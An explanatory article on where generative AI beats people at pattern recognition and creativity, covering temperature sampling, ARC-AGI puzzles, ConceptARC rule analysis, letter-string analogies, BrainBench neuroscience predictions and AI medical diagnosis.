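# Where generative AI outperforms people at pattern recognition and creative alternatives, and where it does not

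## What is being compared: pattern recognition, creativity and language models

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or computer code in response to a request. The best-known kind is the language model, which is trained to predict text and answers by producing one small piece of text at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Researchers have given these systems psychological tests, puzzles, medical cases, writing assignments and unsolved mathematical problems, and compared the results with people's. Much of this work concerns pattern recognition and creativity. Pattern recognition means detecting a regularity in examples or data and applying it to new cases. Creativity is, roughly, the ability to produce something new and worthwhile. Interpreting a score on either ability requires knowing how the model generated its answer and what the test measures.

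### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of a word. Google Cloud's developer documentation page *Content generation parameters* puts a token at about four characters, so 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 words. In training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The trained model can then compute, for any stretch of text, the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

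For the prompt "The cat sat on the", *Using Models / Temperature*, by the developer leerob, gives made-up but plausible probabilities for the next word: 52% for "mat", 25% for "floor", 13% for "couch", and small shares for "table", "bed" and "chair". The program draws one of these words at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If it draws "floor", it adds the word to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the word after "The cat sat on the floor". This repeats until the answer ends, so one different word near the beginning can change the rest of a story.

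Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, give the formula. The model first assigns each candidate token i a raw score z_i, and the token's probability is then

p_i = exp(z_i / t) / Σ_j exp(z_j / t)

where t is the temperature and the sum runs over all the candidates. A small t stretches the gaps between the scores, so the leading word takes nearly everything. A large t shrinks the gaps and gives the stragglers a chance. The figures for the cat belong to a temperature of 0.8. Halving the temperature amounts to squaring each probability and rescaling the set so that it adds up to one; doubling it amounts to taking square roots and rescaling.

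| Next word | Temperature 0.4 | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 76% | 52% | 34% |
| floor | 18% | 25% | 23% |
| couch | 5% | 13% | 17% |
| table | 1% | 6% | 11% |
| bed | under 1% | 3% | 8% |
| chair | under 1% | 2% | 7% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program takes the most probable token every time, and the cat always sits on the mat. *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing model outputs, shows the effect of temperature on a longer text. One prompt to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 456 words at temperature 0 and 382 words at temperature 2.0, while lexical diversity, a measure of how varied the vocabulary is, rose from 48% to 61%. Each figure comes from a single answer, and some of the rise may be due to length, because shorter texts tend to repeat fewer words.

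A model trained only to predict text continues the text it is given, which is different from answering questions. Post-training is the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. For mathematics and programming, a check on whether the result is correct can replace the human raters. Post-training changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, so a chat model given "The cat sat on the" may well supply "mat" and then ask what the user would like to do with the sentence. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2-Chat surrounded its stories with conversation even when told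 not to. They avoided this by starting the model's reply themselves with the words "Here it is:".

Many recent models also generate working before the answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), this "thinking" is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, which the company launched in November 2026. Models generate this working token by token, just as they generate the answer, and the answer depends on it.

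Random draws account for most of the difference between one answer and the next. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), nearly every repeat of a request at temperature 0.7 gave a new text. At temperature 0, the share of distinct outputs was still about 24% for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 9% for Meta's Llama 3.1-8b. In a September 2025 analysis that the programmer Willison quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines traced the variation at temperature 0 mainly to server load. Servers process requests from many users in batches, whose size changes with demand, and the arithmetic rounds slightly differently depending on batch size. These rounding differences can be enough to swap two tokens that are almost equally probable.

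A language model can word its answers differently from run to run and still get the same score. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), three runs of GPT-5 on the same programming task each succeeded about 96% of the time, although the test cases could differ. Repeated runs matter more now that some developers have removed the temperature setting. GPT-5 does not let users choose a temperature, and Anthropic warned in October 2026 that a request that sets one can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Researchers who study such a model cannot turn the randomness down, so they have to collect several answers.

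### Two kinds of pattern recognition

"Pattern recognition" covers two tasks that differ in how much evidence the solver gets. One is rule induction, in which the solver sees a few examples and must work out the rule that produced them, as in a number series or a grid puzzle. Someone who sees 3, 6, 12 and writes 24 has induced the rule "double it". But those three numbers also fit other rules, such as adding 3, then 6, then 9, which makes the next number 21. Much of the difficulty is in choosing the rule the puzzle's author intended.

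The other task is to find regularities in a body of data far too large for a person to read, such as a hospital's archive of images or decades of scientific papers. The difficulty is that the data contains irrelevant regularities along with useful ones. *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* describes a system that successfully classified malignant skin cancers from photographs. One of its important cues was the presence of a ruler, which was less likely to appear in photographs of harmless growths but has no bearing on whether a growth is malignant.

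Training a language model is pattern extraction on this large scale. The model gives "mat" a high probability after "the cat sat on the" because English texts so often continue that way. Rule induction comes later, when a user types a few examples into the prompt and asks for the next case. A test can easily confuse the two, because a model may solve a puzzle by drawing on many similar ones in its training text. Designers who want to measure rule induction therefore need puzzles unlike any in that text.

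### What counts as creative

Psychologists commonly define creativity as requiring both novelty and usefulness. This excludes a random string of letters, which is new but useless, and a faithful copy of a good recipe, which is useful but not new. Peeperkorn and colleagues adopt this definition, citing Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, and interpret usefulness broadly enough to cover art, where it means something close to quality or value.

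The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden adds surprise to the list. Her essay *Creativity in a Nutshell*, which is older than today's language models, defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas or artefacts that are "new, surprising, and valuable". She also asks to whom an idea has to be new. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but it is new to her, and Boden counts it as a truly imaginative remark. This judgement is harder to make about a language model, because its training text almost certainly includes *Macbeth* and a reader cannot easily tell a fresh comparison from a remembered one.

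Tests of creativity usually draw on one of two mental processes. Divergent thinking means producing many different answers to a question with no single right one, such as what a brick could be used for. In the Divergent Association Task, for example, the test-taker lists ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. Convergent thinking means finding the one answer that satisfies several constraints. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the Remote Associates Test, in which the test-taker sees three words and has to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese".

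Boden herself divides creativity by the kind of idea that results. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Cartoonists used to draw Ken Livingstone, the first elected Mayor of London, as a newt, and the joke worked because the public knew he was fond of newts. Boden insists on such a link between the combined ideas. She writes that a computer could produce new combinations forever, but to make good ones it would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and comparably subtle ways of forming and judging connections.

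Exploratory creativity finds something unnoticed within an established style, without changing its rules. For example, a street artist might discover that a familiar way of sketching can also convey the hint of a smile. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think of things that were unthinkable in the old style. In *The Types of Creativity*, du Sautoy gives the example of Arnold Schoenberg's atonal music, which abandoned the system of keys that had organised Western music for centuries. In an essay for IAI, a philosophy and ideas website, Boden remarks that most people, even specialists in creativity, mention only combinational creativity.

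### Terms for judging a comparison

Performance is the score that a person or a model gets on a test, and competence is the general ability the test is meant to measure. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the difference with infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity but stare longer at an object that floats without support. A person or a model can have an ability and still score low, and a person and a machine can get the same score for different reasons.

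Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure in the population that takes it. A test can be valid for people but not for machines. Schapiro and colleagues give the example of the digit span test, a common part of human intelligence testing, which would be a poor test of a computer because working memory does not limit computers the way it limits people. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, and found that only 53.4% of the articles introducing them presented evidence of construct validity.

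Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It lets a model score well on a reasoning test by recalling answers. Reusing material raises this risk, and Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks took data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

Many studies report the gap between people and models as Hedges' g, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are), with a correction for small samples. If people average 50 points, a model's answers average 55, and the standard deviation is 10 in both groups, then g is about 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average model answer would beat about 69% of the human ones. Hedges' g makes it possible to compare studies that use different scales, but it describes averages and doesn't directly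 measure the best answers in either group.

### Four common beliefs

Many people believe that machines can find patterns but cannot create. In HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), Dawei Wang and Haipeng Shen, professors at the University of Hong Kong, say that AI is good at summarising knowledge but cannot innovate or create new knowledge, "at least not yet". This is a claim about ability, which a discovery by a machine could refute. Boden reports a stricter view, that no computer could be creative whatever it produced. People who hold this view argue that the creativity is really the programmer's, that the machine has no consciousness or values, or that art is communication between human beings. They would not call a computer creative even if it had composed Beethoven's Ninth, so no test score can be evidence against their view. Boden leaves that dispute aside and asks whether a computer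 can produce ideas that at least appear creative, which experiments can test.

A related belief is that models only recombine their training data. Shen comes close to it when he tells HKU Bulletin that language models are "regression models trained on human data"; regression means fitting a formula to existing observations. *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* makes the more guarded claim that models may solve some problems by "approximate retrieval", which is closer to recalling similar material than to abstract reasoning. Boden counts an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas as creative if it has a point. The belief therefore rules out creativity in her sense only if it means that models can neither find worthwhile combinations nor explore or transform a style.

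Some people believe that AI is now more creative than humans. Schapiro and colleagues note that researchers already use word-association scores to claim that models are more or less creative than people. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI could take over some creative jobs. That could happen without AI being more creative than people, since an employer might replace an illustrator with a cheaper but less inventive system.

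The last belief is that a higher temperature makes a model more creative. Google Cloud tells developers that higher temperatures "can lead to more diverse or creative results". Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, also links the setting to creativity, though it warns that too high a value produces nonsense. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) describes a high-temperature response as "more creative, unpredictable, and even a little playful". All three descriptions conflate variety with creativity. The originality of a single answer, judged alone, is a different quantity from how much many answers to the same question differ from each other. Raising the temperature spreads the draws over more words, but the formula includes no measure of whether the result is useful.

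## Inferring a rule from a few examples: grid puzzles and letter strings

The best-known test of rule induction for AI is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Its puzzles are coloured grids with no words. The solver sees a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, works out what changed, and makes the same change to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people acquire very early, such as what an object is, how to count and what a reflection looks like. Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on the puzzles and has released two harder versions. The original is now called ARC-AGI-1.

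### A worked grid puzzle

*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses as an illustration an ARC puzzle in which any group of fewer than three connected squares of the same colour turns green. In the first example of a small made-up version, a black grid contains a red block of four squares and a separate red pair. The block stays red and the pair turns green. In the second example, a red column of three squares stays red and a single red square turns green. The solver has to infer the rule from these examples and apply it to a new grid, which contains a red block of five, a red pair and a single red square.

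Someone who has found the rule colours both the pair and the single square green. But the two examples also fit another rule, that the smallest shape turns green, which would leave the pair red. ARC gives no partial credit, so that answer scores zero. A third example could exclude this second rule, but some other rule would still fit, as with the number series 3, 6, 12.

People are good at guessing the intended rule, but they aren't always right. Ahn and colleagues gave 75 of the original puzzles to 260 people, allowing three attempts at each and telling them after every attempt whether it was right. Accuracy averaged about 90% among the 40 supervised participants and about 80% among the 220 who took part online. Many of the mistakes were shared, with five or more people submitting the same wrong grid. People seem to bring similar expectations to a puzzle, which presumably helps them when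 its author is also a person.

A language model usually receives the puzzle as numbers. Each colour has a code from 0 to 9, so a row with two red squares followed by three black ones becomes 2 2 0 0 0. A person sees a red block at a glance, whereas the model has to work it out from the positions of the 2s in successive rows. The codes also have a numerical order, which the colours lack.

### From 3% to 95.8% on the grid puzzles

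AI systems took years to do well on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, scored 76% on a low-effort setting and 88% on a high-effort one. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 all at 98.5%.

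ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but uses rules with several steps, each depending on the one before. The foundation estimates that people need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the originals. The released version of o3 scored 3% in May 2025 (*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*). By December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, the best result ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model at that point. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026, according to Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% that November.

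Small systems without internet access have improved almost as fast. The foundation's annual competition requires entries to run offline on limited hardware, so nobody has to send the private puzzles to an AI company. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an openly available model each write and test a short program that transforms the grids. Another copy then inspects their solutions and revises the answer. Before submitting an answer, the system can discard any program that fails to reproduce the examples. This check doesn't remove rival rules such as "the smallest shape turns green", because they reproduce the examples too.

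How these scores compare with people's depends on what "solvable by humans" means. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every puzzle. A study of 1,729 online workers, cited in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, found averages of 76% on the public training puzzles and 64% on the harder public evaluation set. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested more than 400 members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The average test-taker scored 60%.

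Vahdati and colleagues list human performance as 100% on every version of ARC, a figure that reflects the combined results of a group of people. In May 2025, o3 scored far below the average test-taker, but GPT-6.2 Astra now scores far above.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to work them out by experimenting, which means producing the examples needed to infer the rules.

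The score depends on how many levels the model completes and how many actions it needs. For each level, the testers divide a human baseline number of actions by the model's number and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25% on that level. At 50 actions it scores 4%, and the testers end the attempt there. Later levels count for more, so a model that matches the baseline on the first two of five levels and then gets stuck scores 20% for the game.

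When ARC-AGI-3 launched, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Six months later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the adapted setup in November 2026.

The two setups differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. On the standard setup it keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself, like a person who forgets everything after each move except what is on a notepad. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it grows too long. In July 2026, OpenAI complained about an earlier version of the standard setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% because the official setup discarded its reasoning after every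 action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the effect of changing that. ARC Prize replied that using a single setup for everyone made the comparison fair. It now publishes both kinds of result.

The adapted figure is the better one to compare with people, because human players keep their memories between moves. The adaptation consists of general features of OpenAI's service and gives no advice about the games, unlike software written with particular games in mind. In an early trial, researchers at Duke University built a control program around Claude Opus 4.6 after seeing three of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game they had not seen, and left it at 0.0% on another.

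On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median among players who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, across the 25 public games, and the private games are harder. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. All ten players finished one public game, while only two of 14 finished another. People were much cheaper, however. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the set's 55 games, while the human testers earned about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses.

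These results are hard to reconcile with the belief that models only recall similar material. The scored games are private, and their designers made them unlike the public ones. While playing, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact notes on how each game worked, such as the lengths of moving parts and the order in which to change them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls the system impressive but says the key question is how robust this ability is. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a test.

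The result also does not extend to language models in general. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. Some of that drop may come from the setup, but a model can still be good at inferring rules from given examples and very poor at finding them by experiment.

### Right answers from unintended rules

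High scores on the static puzzles may partly reflect practice. A developer can have a model generate new ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. In one of the foundation's tests, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to code 3 as green and code 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. This is good evidence that the model's training data included the ARC format, though it isn't evidence that the data included the private puzzles.

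Checking the rule behind each answer is a more direct way to find out what a model has learned. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style puzzles designed to be easy for people, with 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one attempt per puzzle and had to give both the finished grid and the rule in words. They presented the puzzles as numbers and as images, with and without letting the models write and run Python code. The human results came from an earlier study in which online participants saw the puzzles as images.

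| Correct grids, medium reasoning effort | Numbers | Numbers, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73% | not tested |

With numbers as input, o3 slightly outscored people. The researchers next sorted the rules by hand into three classes. A rule was "correct-intended" if it matched the puzzle designer's idea, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the examples another way, and "incorrect" if it did not fit them.

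In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a stack of coloured shapes. A human participant wrote that rule, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave an equivalent one: remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions and keep everything in between. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code, and delete the first two. This happened to fit every example, so the researchers classed it as correct-unintended, but it produced the wrong grid for the new case. o3 proposed deleting all the smallest shapes, which did not fit the examples.

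An unintended rule can also give the right answer. Another puzzle shows a row of colours and asks for the one in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appear least often, sort their codes and return the second smallest, and the resulting grid was correct. The rule works for a row coded 2, 5, 8 because the middle code is also the second smallest. If the first two colours swap places, the row becomes 5, 2, 8, and the rule still returns 5 even though the middle colour is now 2.

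When o3 worked from numbers with Python available, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was also about 27% for Gemini, compared with about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. People's rules more often mentioned objects, shapes and lines, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values.

The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. Some participants wrote nothing useful, and others were too vague. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, the human share would rise to about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since a person who draws the right grid but explains it carelessly has probably understood the puzzle, but the size of the gap is still uncertain. The classification also involved judgement. When four researchers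 independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average.

Because a stated rule might not reflect how a model reached its answer, Beger and colleagues also checked whether models' rules matched their grids. In over 90% of the cases they examined, the grid was what the rule would produce. But when they ran 48 test cases three times, the class of the rule stayed the same across all three runs in only about 55% of cases, so a model that finds the intended idea on one run may miss it on the next.

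### Whether an unintended rule counts as a failure

One objection is that a rule that fits the examples and gives the right answer is a valid pattern even if the puzzle designer didn't intend it, so marking it down penalises a model for not thinking like the designer. Beger and colleagues partly agree. They do not call such rules incorrect, and they note that patterns people would overlook can be what a scientist wants from a machine, for instance in protein sequences.

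The comparison may also be unfair to the models, because they received only the colour codes, which ConceptARC's designers meant to be arbitrary labels. From the numbers alone, "5 is larger than 2" is as real a feature of the puzzle as "this shape is above that one". People never saw the numbers, so they could not have used them. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether people would take the same shortcuts if they had to work from rows of digits.

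The reply is a convincing defence of the models' pattern recognition, but not of the claim usually based on ARC scores, that a high-scoring model has learned the same general ideas as a person and will apply them elsewhere. Rearranging the colours breaks Claude's second-smallest rule but not "take the middle one". In practice, this matters only if new cases differ from the examples in ways that break the rule, which may never happen within a fixed format. Preliminary experiments by the same team suggest that models are also overfitted to the usual number codes in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

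All three models in the study date from 2025, and the researchers did not use the highest reasoning settings, so the 27% is not an estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. A current model might find the intended rule nearly every time, but high accuracy alone would not show this, because o3 also had high accuracy without doing so.

### The same puzzles as images

The largest differences in the ConceptARC results come from the form of the input. Without Python, o3 scored 77.1% on puzzles presented as numbers but 5.6% on the same puzzles presented as images. Someone who saw only the image score would conclude that the model could hardly infer rules.

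Much of the models' difficulty with images was in reading them. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, and a grid of the wrong size scores zero however good the rule. With Python available, they could use image-processing software to locate the squares, which raised o3's score to 29.2%. The rules the models wrote show that accuracy overstated their understanding when they worked from numbers and understated it when they worked from images. With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced correct grids for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%.

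The recent ARC-AGI-3 scores don't show whether this weakness remains, because the models play from a text version of each frame while people look at a screen. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the video game Pokémon FireRed from images alone, which suggests progress. But one long game with well-known rules is little evidence of how a current model would do on ConceptARC's pictures. Reading medical images is a different task, since it depends on patterns learned from many earlier cases.

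### Letter strings and altered alphabets

An older dispute about rule induction concerns letter-string puzzles, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed in 1985 as a simplified setting for studying analogy. For example, if "abc" changes to "abd", what should "ijk" change to? Most people answer "ijl", inferring that the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. The answer "ijd" is also defensible, if the rule is that the last letter becomes "d", but few people find it natural.

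Beger and colleagues review how language models have done on such puzzles. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 solved them about as well as people did. Other researchers then changed the puzzles in ways that made little difference to people. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, for example, altered the alphabet. If solvers are told that the alphabet begins g, t, m, r, b, k and that "gtm" changes to "gtr", they should change "tmr" to "tmb". A solver that uses the ordinary alphabet will answer "tms". GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse on puzzles like this than on the originals.

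The alphabet appears in order many times in any large body of text, so a model could do well on the original puzzles by relying on that sequence. The altered version tests whether a model can apply the rule "take the next letter" without relying on its memory of which letter usually comes next. The finding counts against the claim that GPT-3 had a general ability to draw analogies, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 date from 2020 and 2023. Models that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game may well cope with an unfamiliar alphabet, but only a test on current models could settle that.

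Models seem to be getting better at drawing inferences from ordinary prose. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapts a detective board game in which players read a case piece by piece and answer open questions about it. Over nine months of 2025, the models tested rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to roughly the top 5%. Models trained to reason before answering had an advantage early in a case, when there was little evidence. The cases ranged from 1,900 to 4,000 words, and the models did worse on the longer ones.

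## Finding regularities in large bodies of evidence: scientific results and medical diagnosis

A grid puzzle gives the solver all the evidence, but predicting an experiment's result or diagnosing a patient from their symptoms depends on mostly weak evidence scattered across thousands of earlier studies or cases. Language models have an obvious advantage here because they can train on far more text than a person can read.

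### Why wide reading helps

Many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose each study on a question points to the right answer 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority of 11 studies will then be right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 studies about 98% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because studies share methods, assumptions and sometimes mistakes.

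Training a language model has an effect similar to tallying what many texts report, though the model does not actually count. A tendency that recurs across many texts, even with exceptions, shifts the probabilities the model gives to later words. This can happen even if the model could not quote any of those texts.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, gave an existing model extra training on a collection of 332,807 abstracts and 123,085 full articles from 20 years of neuroscience, about 1.3 billion tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need roughly 20 years to read it all. Each training pass through the text took about 65 hours of processor time.

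### BrainBench: picking the real result of an experiment

The same team built BrainBench, a test of whether models can predict the results of neuroscience experiments, and later published the study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Each question pairs a 2023 abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with an altered version that has the same background and methods but a different result. The altered version might swap the roles of two brain regions or turn a decrease into an increase, with later sentences adjusted so that the abstract still makes sense. The test-taker has to pick the original. Neuroscientists wrote 200 of the altered versions, and GPT-4 generated another 100.

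The human baseline came from 171 neuroscientists with an average of ten years' experience, who each judged nine pairs online. The models were openly available ones such as Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral and Galactica. The researchers did not ask them which abstract was real. They measured each abstract's perplexity, which is a number for how surprising a text is to a model, and counted the less surprising abstract as the model's choice. For a text of t tokens,

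perplexity = exp( −(1/t) Σ log p_i )

where p_i is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the ones before it. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. If the altered version has a less expected third token, with a probability of 1/64, the perplexity rises to 8 and the model "chooses" the original.

The models averaged 81.4% and the neuroscientists 63.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so the neuroscientists did as well as someone who knew about 27% of the answers and guessed the rest. The equivalent figure for the models is about 63%. All 15 models beat the human average, and the models also did better in each of the five subfields. The human score rose only to 66.2% when counting just the fifth of answers for which the neuroscientists rated their expertise on the abstract highest.

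To find out where the advantage came from, Luo and colleagues gave the models only the sentences containing the result, without the background and methods. Accuracy fell sharply. It also fell when they replaced parts of an abstract with sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. The models were therefore using the details of the study, not relying only on an odd phrase in the altered sentence. People and models also found different pairs difficult. The models' difficulty rankings had an average correlation of 0.75 with each other, but only 0.15 with the human ranking.

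Contamination is a serious concern with published abstracts. One of the team's checks compared each abstract's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If a text is hard to compress but easy for a model to predict, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern. The BrainBench abstracts did not, but neither did scientific articles known to be in Galactica's training data, so the check can't rule out that an abstract appeared once or twice in a model's training data.

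As a stronger check for contamination, researchers trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts. The smallest scored 63%, about the same as the neuroscientists, and the largest scored 72%. Contamination cannot explain these scores, but it might explain some of the gap between 72% and 81.4%.

The comparison is too narrow to show that models predict experiments better than scientists do. Scientists write abstracts after they know the results, and the way they introduce a study can hint at its outcome. The neuroscientists saw the same hints, but a system trained on word probabilities may be better at detecting them. The task also supplied two possible results, whereas a researcher planning an experiment has to think of the possibilities first. Asking one of these models for its opinion might have produced a worse answer,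 since Luo and colleagues warn that questions in ordinary language can be less reliable than the underlying probabilities. Models post-trained for conversation did worse than the versions without that training.

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed scientific text also did very well on BrainBench. Because the text ran backwards, the models did not find its regularities by following an argument as a reader would. The paper concludes that language models are general pattern learners that don't depend on the structure of human language.

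The scores from these experiments are out of date. The models come from 2022 to 2024, and most were about the size of those that run on a good home computer. Luo and colleagues suspected that step-by-step reasoning would not help, because the answer depends on many noisy signals and little deduction. That guess matters more now, since models that reason at length before answering have become standard.

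### Diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests

Wide reading also helps in medical diagnosis, especially for rare diseases. A general practitioner may never see a particular disorder in their career, while a model's training text may include hundreds of descriptions of it. But many medical tests for AI make the task too easy by asking for the answer after someone has already picked out every relevant fact about the patient.

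The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which directs language models through a diagnosis, works on a more realistic version of the task. It starts with a short description of a patient and has to ask for everything else. Suppose a man has a fever and has lost weight. The system can ask whether he has travelled, order a blood test, read the result, and then decide whether to order a scan or name a disease. If it doesn't ask about travel, it will miss that he has just returned from a region with malaria. As in the ARC-AGI-3 games, part of the difficulty is obtaining the right evidence.

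*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reports that the diagnostic system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. It also spent less to reach a correct diagnosis. Cost matters in this design because a system could otherwise order every available test until one came back positive.

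The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported that the test involved 304 cases and 21 American and British doctors, and asked whether the system was "finding zebras, not recognising horses". The phrase comes from advice to medical students that hoofbeats usually mean a horse. The journal that published the cases chooses them because they are puzzling or instructive, so a system that always suspected something exotic could do well on them and badly in an ordinary clinic.

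Contamination is also possible, because the journal prints each case together with its answer and a model trained after publication may have read both.

Simulated cases leave out a good deal of medical work. A real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or be too ill to answer. A doctor notices that someone is pale, sweating or short of breath before asking anything, and may have to start treatment before the test results arrive. Many people who come to a clinic have nothing seriously wrong with them, and a doctor has to recognise that too. The scores measure how well the system and the physicians find a diagnosis in a written case, not how patients would fare under the system's care.

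### Diagnosis from images

A written case can give the result of a scan in a sentence such as "the appendix is enlarged", which means somebody has already looked at the image and found the appendix. Radiologists keep a clearer advantage over models when the models have to interpret the image themselves.

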